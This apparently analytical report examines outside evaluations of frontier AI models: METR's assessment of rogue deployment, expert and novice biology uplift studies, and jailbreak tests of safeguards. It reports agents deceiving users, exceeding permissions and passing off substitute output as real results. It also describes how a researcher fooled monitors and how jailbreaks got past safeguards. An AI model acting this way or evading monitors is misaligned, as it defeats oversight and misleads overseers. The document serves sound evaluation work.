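"Means" refers to the harmful actions the agents were able to take. METR tested these with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent might do.

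METR judged motive by looking at incidents from public system cards, private company reports and its own tests, and at what behaviour the companies' training might reward. It gave little weight to benchmarks of a model's tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

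Opportunity depends on whether the company would stop the agents. The companies' information about their models' architecture showed that the models could not do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read the chain of thought were likely to work. Real monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many cases of harmful behaviour.

A METR researcher playing the part of a rogue model disabled or fooled Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort. METR points out that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Current models should therefore be easier to catch than the researcher was, because they have to write most of a difficult plan where a monitor can read it. This would no longer hold if a future model could plan without writing.

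METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust in the following months.

The public report did not need the companies' approval, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR also described the compromises it had made. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

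METR also wanted to keep good relations with the companies, so it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The absence of criticism of a particular company therefore does not show that METR found nothing to criticise. This affects the general conclusion less, since METR says that it stands by its claims and that it mentioned all redactions important to them.

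### The second exercise

METR lists a second exercise that ran from August to October 2026. This appears to be its 11-week investigation at Anthropic into how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR published the results on 5 November.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants. In February, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking a similar possibility, that progress could speed up a great deal before AI had fully automated research.

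Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR's earlier doubts about staff surveys apply to this estimate too. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, described in METR's *Featured Research*, the median self-reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that. The two groups used different models, so their answers can't be compared directly. The benchmark trend is better evidence of acceleration, although it relies on Anthropic's own version of a capability index.

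Alongside the investigation, METR reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic still rated this risk as low, but less confidently because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the risk is high. Cotra was less tentative than METR after reading its findings and Anthropic's policy, writing that the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential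 RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders cannot easily check how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

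Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, however, and called their review relatively lightweight. The investigation of AI R&D had far deeper access, but its readers have to trust METR on the evidence they would most want to examine.

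## Probing by subject-matter experts

Expert probing collects opinions of a model from outside specialists, whereas Anthropic's survey collected opinions from employees about a model they used at work. OpenAI used expert probing in the summer of 2025 to help decide whether ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 reached its High threshold in biology, which depends on how much a model can help a novice.

### The procedure and its results

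OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes "Expert Deep Dives" into ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, run code and carry out tasks with many steps. OpenAI invited seven people with backgrounds relevant to biosafety and biosecurity, and each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the agent.

The experts tested the model on end-to-end scenarios, taking a project of their own from start to finish instead of asking isolated questions. Some tasks required only knowledge, such as finding a protocol or working out why an experiment had failed. Others required the model to act, for example by operating biological design software. In a survey afterwards, the experts scored how well the model had completed their tasks, gave a general assessment, judged how much it would help users at various levels, and compared it with other models and resources they knew.

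The average score for completing tasks was about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. The experts rated the model about on par with a specialist on knowledge tasks. It did worse on tasks that required it to act, partly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches.

The experts thought that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would benefit most, since they already have laboratory experience and judgement. With the model, they might do days of research in minutes. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still lack practical skills, and some of the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and waste thousands of dollars. The experts considered a resourceful, persistent novice to be the real threat.

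These comments are more useful than the 7.7 score, which measures how well the model did the experts' tasks, not how much it would help a novice. OpenAI says the experts also scored how much the model would help a novice and someone like themselves, but it left those scores out of the card. The card therefore reports that the experts expected novices to gain less, but not how much less.

OpenAI published even less about GPT-5. It wrote in November 2025 that it had shared the exercise in the system cards for both launches, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives neither the panel size nor any uplift scores. The closest result comes from SecureBio, whose testers manually tested the helpful-only model and found it broadly similar in ability to a helpful-only o3.

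OpenAI ran a second kind of probing on ChatGPT Agent, aimed at the higher Critical threshold. Experts from Signature Science, an organisation that does national security work in the life sciences, designed scenarios to test whether the model could help create a novel threat. They rated each interaction against OpenAI's risk thresholds and placed none at Critical. The model summarised the published literature well, but the experts found that it gave no significant help with new designs beyond what existing resources offered.

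OpenAI treated both models as High but said it had no definitive evidence that they had reached that threshold. For ChatGPT Agent, it cited a series of small improvements over models that were already close to it. The panel's views were consistent with that decision, but also with classifying the model as just below High.

### The o1 tests and a later exercise

OpenAI had tried a simpler version with o1, released in December 2024. It gave six biology experts a week to answer long written questions about biological threats with access to the model. All six said o1 was significantly useful beyond the internet and sped up their searches, but only two said it was significantly helpful for information they would not have found online. So the model mostly saved experts time. A novice who would never have found the information might gain much more from the same answer, if they could use it.

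The American and British government institutes now called CAISI and AISI also tested o1 before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists three techniques: questions, tasks in a virtual environment, and "qualitative probing", in which a scientific expert reviewed the model in operation to understand its abilities and limits in more detail. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped the American institute with the biology tests. The institutes chose the methods themselves, so their probing was part of an independent evaluation.

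It is hard to tell what the probing added. The institutes' public overview gives results for the questions and the tasks but attributes none to qualitative probing, and the British institute did not publish its biology findings. The institutes also called all their findings preliminary because they had limited time.

In April 2026, three SecureBio staff carried out a comparable exercise on GPT-5.5, as part of one of the two outside biology evaluations that OpenAI lists in the model's card. The three, who have PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, held open-ended conversations with two pre-release versions for about 22 hours. They published a written assessment without survey scores and described their fields in enough detail for readers to see what the panel covered.

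SecureBio found the model's scientific reasoning impressive. OpenAI had turned off the content filters, but the model still had its trained refusals and often declined to go into detail in the fields that two of the three experts knew best. This made it difficult for them to assess its knowledge there. It was also difficult to compare the model with GPT-5.4, because the two had different guardrails. SecureBio thought that the model's tendency to give general answers probably limited its value to novices, but that experienced people might still use it to find the points where a project would get stuck. SecureBio was judging a model with some of its safeguards in place, whereas the panel for ChatGPT Agent had a helpful-only version.

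### What experts notice

Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. A written test can include some questions on this, but an expert who follows a whole project can also notice when the model omits a step that every experienced person would take.

Experts are also good at catching answers that look right but are wrong. SecureBio asked ChatGPT Agent to use a biological design program. The model could not install or run it, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. A tester who looked only at the final output could easily have accepted it.

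Experts can sometimes probe a model using knowledge that no test contains. One of SecureBio's testers gave GPT-5.5 a set of samples and a research aim, and asked it what experiments to do. Its proposals largely matched a completed but unpublished study, so it is very unlikely to have memorised the answer. Only someone who knew about the study could have made the comparison.

An expert can also tell which help matters. Imagine a project with three stages, in which a novice working alone has a 90% chance of completing each of the first two and a 5% chance of completing the third. The chance of finishing the whole project is

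0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 4%

A model that makes success at the first two stages certain raises the chance of completing all three only to 5%. A model that leaves those two stages unchanged but raises the third from 5% to 20% brings the overall chance to about 16%. A test that averages accuracy over the three stages would score the first model higher, although the second is far more dangerous. An expert who knows that most attempts fail at the third stage would test that stage first.

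This flexibility also makes probing hard to repeat. Another expert would ask different questions, and the product can change during testing. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, the model apparently stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on the affected tests fell below o3's.

### From a useful answer to a successful novice

Suppose a virologist rates a model highly because its advice would have saved her a week. To succeed with the same model, a novice would have to think of the question and describe the problem well enough to get the same answer. He would also have to recognise wrong answers, put the right ones into practice himself, and keep this up through every stage of the project. The virologist does most of this out of habit, so she may not realise how much of the good result came from her.

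She could also err in the other direction. An explanation that she dismisses as textbook material may be what the novice is missing, and a task that she learned from a mentor may be learnable from videos. Her score for "help to a novice" is a forecast about someone else, and the way to check it is to observe how novices actually do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how access to AI models affects novices' performance in biology. The study was much larger than earlier work such as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot in which volunteers who had never worked in a laboratory used either o1 and the internet or the internet alone. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77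 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

The participants then worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model a virology workflow. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off.

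The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that far more people would succeed. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had been more cautious, but still too optimistic:

| Completed the core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
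| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecast for the group with models was clearly too high, because 4 successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of at most about 13%. The forecasters may not have overestimated the relative advantage, though, since they expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This is only indirect evidence about expert probing, because some of the forecasters were not biologists and they were predicting a trial rather than rating a model they had just used. It does suggest that specialists can misjudge how far novices will get.

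Experts can also be too pessimistic about what beginners can do. The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells difficult, since people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to assess cells by eye from a mentor, but 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded.

### What the trial shows about models

With so few successes, the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect, so the difference between 5.2% and 6.6% doesn't prove that the models did nothing. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

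Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the group with models, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, 13.5 percentage points more than in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. In an analysis combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

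The participants' experience also fits what the ChatGPT Agent panel had said about wrong details. On the DNA assembly task, the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right materials about as often as those without. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the study, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. This is a reason to be cautious about any survey of usefulness among people who have not yet tried the work.

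The participants used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only for the last two weeks. Today's models are stronger, but GPT-5.5's higher score on SecureBio's virology test is weak evidence that novices would now succeed. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, compared with 42% for o3. But o3 had already scored far above the human experts, who averaged 22.6%, and it was among the models that made little measurable difference in the laboratory.

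There are better reasons to expect newer models to help more. If they suggest fewer wrong materials, they remove one of the participants' obstacles. People are also getting better at using models, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, the novices also lacked manual skill, which improved written answers may not supply.

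The trial was also easier than a real project in some respects. The laboratory was fully equipped, the tasks were separate, and some were simplified. Completing all of them would not have shown that someone could set up a laboratory or carry out the whole workflow alone.

Only a new trial could show how much current models help. By the usual formula, it would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%. Measuring how many steps each person completes is probably more practical, because even participants who fail would provide useful data.

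### Averages from small panels

Laboratory trials take months, so developers will go on asking experts. The temptation is to summarise the answers with an average, which works badly when the panel is small. Imagine that five experts rate a model's help to a novice from 1 (none) to 5 (decisive), and that their scores are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation *s* is 1.14. The 95% interval for the mean is

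3.4 ± 2.78 × 1.14 / √5 = 3.4 ± 1.42

or about 2.0 to 4.8. (The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the familiar 1.96 because five scores give only a rough idea of how much experts in general disagree.) The interval covers most of the scale. It is compatible with experts typically seeing little help and with experts typically seeing a great deal. To narrow it to half a point either way, the developer would need about 23 experts with the same spread of opinion.

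Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes a random sample of experts, whereas developers invite people they know of. The formula also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is equal to the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has established.

The same problem affects the published results. OpenAI did not report how much the seven scores behind its 7.7 varied. If their standard deviation was 1.5 points, an invented but reasonable figure, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6.3 to 9.1. Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence when the group is small. All six of the o1 experts found the model significantly useful, but even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with only 61% of such experts agreeing (0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61).

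A developer can learn more from a single case than from the average score. In the invented panel, the expert who gave a 5 may have tried a scenario in which the model solved the step where projects like hers usually fail. If she saved the conversation and explained why the step is hard, a second expert can check whether the advice is correct. The developer can repeat the request 50 times to see how often the model gives the same help, and ask people to look for the answer with an ordinary search engine. If the advice is correct and they can't find it, the developer knows that the model can provide material help at that step. The four lower scores do not weaken this finding, because those experts may have tried something else.

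The developer would learn from the case which step to test with real novices and which answers its safeguards need to block, but the case would not show that a novice could complete the project.

Finding no such case is only mildly reassuring. If a model gives material help in 5% of realistic scenarios and seven experts try five each, the chance that none of the 35 attempts will elicit such help is 0.95³⁵, or about 17%.

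### Selection, comparison and disagreement

The developer usually picks the experts and could favour people who worry less. A more common problem is that a panel of virologists may miss what a chemist would see. Publishing the experts' fields and experience, as SecureBio did, at least lets readers spot such gaps. How the experts were chosen matters a lot for the average score, but it hardly matters for a documented case, because whether a piece of dangerous advice is correct doesn't depend on who obtained it.

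The lack of a control group is harder to address. An expert who says that the model saved her a week is estimating how long the work would have taken without it. OpenAI asked its panel to compare ChatGPT Agent with other models and resources, but the experts made those comparisons from memory.

Blind comparison is better. For GPT-5, OpenAI had 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement try to get help planning violent attacks. Each request went to GPT-5 and o3 at the same time, and the testers did not know which model wrote each reply. They judged GPT-5's replies safer 65% of the time. In a similar comparison on biological weapons, the figure was 60%, with an interval of 53% to 67%. The testers in these red-teaming campaigns rated safety, but experts could rate usefulness to a novice in the same way.

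Such a comparison shows only whether one model gives more help than another. To find out whether a model gives more help than the internet, some participants have to work without the model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats using the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. This design provides a proper control group at a fraction of the cost of a laboratory trial, although it measures written answers and not laboratory work.

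Experts also disagree, and the reason is unclear when each one chooses their own tasks. A score of 2 and a score of 5 may come from a strict and a lenient rater, or from a hard and an easy scenario. To separate these explanations, several experts should score the same conversations against the same written criteria. In another GPT-5 campaign, red teamers working with GPT-5 or o3 tried to get the most complete answers they could to ten fixed rubrics, which made it possible to compare the whole distribution of scores. If experts still disagree about the same conversation, the developer should publish the range of scores and each side's reasons, because one expert may have noticed a wrong step that the others missed.

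## What outsiders can establish about safeguards

The biology experts who probed OpenAI's helpful-only models learned nothing about the safeguards on the public product. Showing that safeguards hold is different from showing that a model has an ability. One working attack on a browser shows that the model can write one, but whether its safeguards hold depends on who is trying to get past them and which version of the product they are using.

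### The adversary and the configuration

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company designed that model's cyber safeguards against adversaries such as mid-tier states, terrorist groups and criminals who currently lack the skill or resources for a catastrophic attack, and moderately skilled people who attack poorly protected systems in bulk. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would find the work slow and expensive. OpenAI therefore doesn't claim that its safeguards block every forbidden answer, so a tester who extracts one has not refuted what the company claims.

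An adversary's access matters as much as their skill. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that data filtering, which leaves some data out of a model's training, was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Filtering could therefore stop someone who uses the downloaded model as it is but fail against someone who trains it further.

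A single model can also have several sets of safeguards. With its standard cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing code to prove that a software flaw is exploitable. OpenAI found that it completed 92% in Daybreak Blue, a less restricted setting for vetted defenders. Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get stricter safeguards than the standard ones. The exploit-writing results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) come from Daybreak Blue, so they don't show what an ordinary user can do with the model.

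OpenAI recommends that anyone reporting a safeguard test describe the configuration, the method of attack and the effort allowed.

### What 200 blocked requests show

Outside testers who break a model's safeguards show that an attacker with the same resources could do so too, but a failed attempt shows only that the effort they put in was not enough.

Suppose a team samples 200 harmful requests from a large collection and the safeguards block all of them. By the same calculation as for a model that fails every attempt at a task, the true rate at which such requests get through is at most

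1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

at 95% confidence. Even this is less comforting than it sounds. If the rate were 1.5%, someone who sent 100 such requests would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰), provided that nobody suspended the account.

The bound applies only to requests like those in the collection. An adaptive adversary will change requests that the system blocks and keep whatever works. The resulting requests may be unlike any in the collection, so the 200 blocked requests put no upper limit on the adversary's success rate.

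OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how large the difference can be. The model responded safely to 94.3% of a test set of severe biology requests taken from real use, synthetic examples and red teaming. It refused only 10.3% of severe biology attacks that other AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Both tests measured the model's own refusals, without the filters around it. OpenAI selected the attacks for their difficulty, so the 10.3% figure isn't typical of ordinary use, but the 94.3% figure alone would have been a very poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

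Astra refused 98.2% of the same biology attacks and 91.5% of the cyber attacks, where Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but the attacks were aimed at Astra's predecessors. OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which the attacker converses with the model and adjusts its strategy. The model passes only if it resists every attempt within a given budget. Even a model with a 91.5% chance of resisting each attempt, independently of the others, would resist ten in a row only 41% of the time. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, which is more persuasive evidence of progress than the refusal rates.

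### Testing with and without safeguards

An independent team can learn most by running the same tasks with the safeguards off, with them on, and with them on while the team attacks them. If the team tests only with the safeguards on and the model fails a task, it can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was incapable of the task. Comparing the runs also shows whether a jailbreak damages the model's abilities, which would make the jailbreak less useful to an attacker.

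OpenAI made such a comparison itself for GPT-5.6 Sol, using a set of cybersecurity tasks called CyberGym:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Blocking off, no jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Blocking off, with the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search | 83.0% |
| Safeguards on, with the same jailbreak | 10.0% |
| Strengthened safeguards, with the same jailbreak | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability, so the safeguards caused the fall from 83% to 10%. The final 0% is good evidence that OpenAI stopped this attack, but it is little help in predicting whether the safeguards would stop the next one.

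AISI tested GPT-5.5's abilities and safeguards separately. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI stressed that its capability results do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can access. Several incidents during cyber tests in 2026 showed that testers who switch safeguards off need a secure environment.

### What testers found and whether they checked the fixes

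After a successful attack, the developer usually changes the safeguards, so the result no longer describes the current system. Only a new test can show whether the new system is better. The table covers four outside tests of OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the two from 2025, and its system cards describe the other two.

| Test | Finding | OpenAI's response | Outside retest |
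| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, security of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two new vulnerabilities | Fixed within one business day | None reported |
| AISI, biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | Changes to the product, account enforcement and classifiers | Yes, in repeated rounds |
| AISI, cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, 2026 | A universal jailbreak | Several updates | Not possible for the final version |
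| AISI, cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6, 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Mitigated the reported jailbreaks | Several rounds, but none reported after the last fixes |

Unlike the other cases, CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent concerned attacks on the product's user. CAISI found vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made these vulnerabilities useless, but then got around those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with an attack on the AI itself. The full attack worked about half the time. A reviewer reading a description of the product might well have accepted CAISI's first conclusion.

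OpenAI deserves credit for fixing the problem quickly. But it does not report that CAISI tested the fix, so the public evidence that the fix works comes from OpenAI itself.

AISI's biological work was more thorough in this respect. Its testers repeatedly attacked prototypes of the safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round. The two teams met about once a week from May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

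In the GPT-5.5 test, AISI's experts needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. This refuted any claim that the safeguards they tested would withstand a skilled team for a day. AISI could not check the updated safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external red-teaming campaigns. That is a useful check that known attacks no longer work, but it does not cover the new attacks a skilled attacker would look for.

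AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that a new jailbreak would not have been hard to find. In every round of testing before launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours, and these appeared to preserve the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce each reported jailbreak and had blocked the known ones by launch, but AISI warned that further testing would probably find similar ones.

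### Measuring the effort

Skilled testers can usually get past a model's safeguards, so the effort they need is often the most informative result. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of malicious request. Reporting only that both were jailbroken would leave out most of what a developer or regulator needs to know.

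A real attacker might need much more time than the testers did. When testing GPT-5.6, AISI could read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policies and live feedback from its classifiers. In the 2025 biological tests, OpenAI had also turned off its system for banning accounts. A successful attack under these conditions is therefore weaker evidence of practical danger. If testers fail even with this help, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards are good.

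Only one attacker has to find a universal jailbreak, and others can then copy it. Automation could also reduce the expert time needed to find one. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An estimate of the effort needed to break a model's safeguards can therefore go out of date even if the safeguards stay the same.

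The results for Astra, from September 2026, look better for OpenAI. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were based on how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and how much it damaged the model's abilities. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so their failure to find such a jailbreak is stronger evidence for the safeguards than it would be with ordinary access. But OpenAI does not say how many hours they spent, so it is hard to judge how much effort the safeguards withstood.

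OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them. Its red-teamers had an advantage over the outside organisations because much of their work used Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. The outside organisations may also have tested after OpenAI added these protections. Astra is probably harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6, since OpenAI's adaptive test also suggests this, but the outside result alone could not have shown that no serious weakness remained.

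### What reviewers can check

Reviewers who examine the documents can ask whether the argument for the safeguards is sound. The Frontier Model Forum suggests checking whether the developer has considered all the relevant threats and whether several layers of protection prevent one failure from defeating the whole system. It also warns against overconfidence about what adversaries can't do.

A reviewer can sometimes use simple arithmetic to check whether layers of safeguards fail independently. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6's misuse monitor caught 74.9% of a set of challenging cybersecurity cases from the prompts and 79.8% from the model's output. If the two checks missed cases independently, both would miss about 5% (0.251 × 0.202), and together they would catch 95%. The overall figure was 80.6%. Assuming that this counts a case as caught if either check flagged it, checking the prompts added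 less than one percentage point to what the output check caught alone, because the two checks missed mostly the same cases. In biology the overall figure was 94.8%, closer to the 98.7% that independent checks would achieve.

A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the two cyber checks provide little more protection than one. GPT-5.6 has other safeguards, including trained refusals and account bans, so the reviewer should ask how often those catch what the monitor misses.

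In its 2025 tests, AISI found configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Documents alone would not have revealed these faults.

Reviewers should also question claims about what safeguards would have prevented. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the production safeguards it had at the time would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. This may be right, but how well the testing supports it depends on how the test was run. Replaying the agents' original actions would show only that the safeguards block those actions. Testing whether the agents could find another way would require letting them continue after being blocked.

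### What experts can judge

Subject-matter experts can judge whether the content that still gets past safeguards matters. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on BioTIER, which contains biology requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

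The remaining 17.1% of harmful requests are harder to interpret. SecureBio noted in its assessment of Sol that the answers a model gives instead of refusing can vary substantively in risk. A virologist can read these answers and tell which ones give dangerous help. Showing her the helpful-only model's answers to the same requests would also let her see whether the safeguards had removed the dangerous detail or only the material around it.

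Experts can also identify where safeguards block too much. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI consulted advisers on its Cyber Frontier Risk Council about legitimate security work that the safeguards might restrict. They advised that much authorised vulnerability research should remain available when it concerns systems the defenders own, open-source software or laboratory environments, and produces only defensive results. They thought some advanced work might be too sensitive for the general public but should be open to verified defenders. These exceptions give attackers a reason to pose as defenders, so outside testers also need to examine how the developer decides who qualifies as a defender.

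## Choosing between open-ended testing and review

Few developers can arrange both an outside test and an outside review of every claim about a model before release. For gpt-oss, OpenAI chose a review and later explained why it thought independent testing would have been a poor fit.

### OpenAI's argument for review

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach its High threshold. OpenAI's reasons for asking outsiders to review its experiments, instead of running their own, amount to three premises:

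1. Answering the question takes large experiments that come close to the worst an attacker could do.
2. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments.
3. Outsiders who repeated similar work would add little.

OpenAI concluded that outsiders would contribute more by examining its methods and results.

The premise about large experiments is mostly right, because the attackers that worried Wallace and colleagues could train the model further after its release. But training took far more resources than asking the fine-tuned model a few hundred biology questions, which SecureBio helped OpenAI do. The premise is therefore a good reason to leave the training to OpenAI, but it doesn't justify leaving the testing to OpenAI as well.

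Few outsiders could have trained gpt-oss on that scale in 2025, but OpenAI could have supplied some of what they lacked. According to ITPro, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give outside assessors model checkpoints, source code and training data, and to let them talk with its researchers. A month earlier, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. With similar access in 2025, a small outside team could perhaps have run its own fine-tuning experiment on OpenAI's computers.

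OpenAI could reply that lending outsiders computers would not give them the skill to use reinforcement learning on a large model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few experts combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field. Learning an unfamiliar training system might also have taken longer than the few weeks available, and a team that relied on OpenAI's code would have inherited its bugs. These reasons justify the choice for gpt-oss fairly well, but they are less convincing as support for a general policy, because a company that plans a release months ahead can bring outsiders in earlier. OpenAI hopes to use reviews wherever access or infrastructure needs make outside testing impractical, though its own decisions partly determine how impractical that testing is.

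The premise that repeating similar work adds little is the weakest of the three. According to the Forum, replication often reveals faults in the original test. A second team would not have to repeat OpenAI's work exactly. OpenAI claimed that no attacker with the resources it assumed could train gpt-oss to High. If one team fails to reach that level, another with different training data may still succeed. The most direct way to test OpenAI's claim would have been to let another team try to beat its result.

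Reviewers can suggest other approaches for the developer to try, which costs far less than a separate experiment. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on error-finding exercises after METR's advice. But the reviewers had to think of their suggestions in advance, and OpenAI acted on only about half of them. People who run an experiment themselves can follow up an odd result right away, and some of the best ideas for elicitation probably come from doing so.

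The correction to ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, supports the case for both review and testing. METR's review drew attention to the test, which had been overestimating performance, by asking for more checks on it. But someone still had to rerun every model to measure the correction's effect.

Even if all three premises are true, they only support choosing a review over having outsiders repeat all the work. A developer could still combine a review with a smaller outside test of the fine-tuned model, which is roughly what OpenAI arranged in biology with SecureBio's help. The case for that combination is easier to defend than the general case for review.

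### A rough model of undetected errors

How much a review misses depends on how many errors appear only when somebody runs the test, and nobody has measured that number.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 findings that a model is below a threshold are wrong. Five are wrong because the developer designed the test badly, for instance by asking questions that do not measure the dangerous ability. The other five are wrong because of an error in running a well-designed test, such as a tool failing unnoticed. Suppose also that reviewers catch 60% of the design errors and none of the errors in running the test, while an outside team that runs its own test catches 40% of each.

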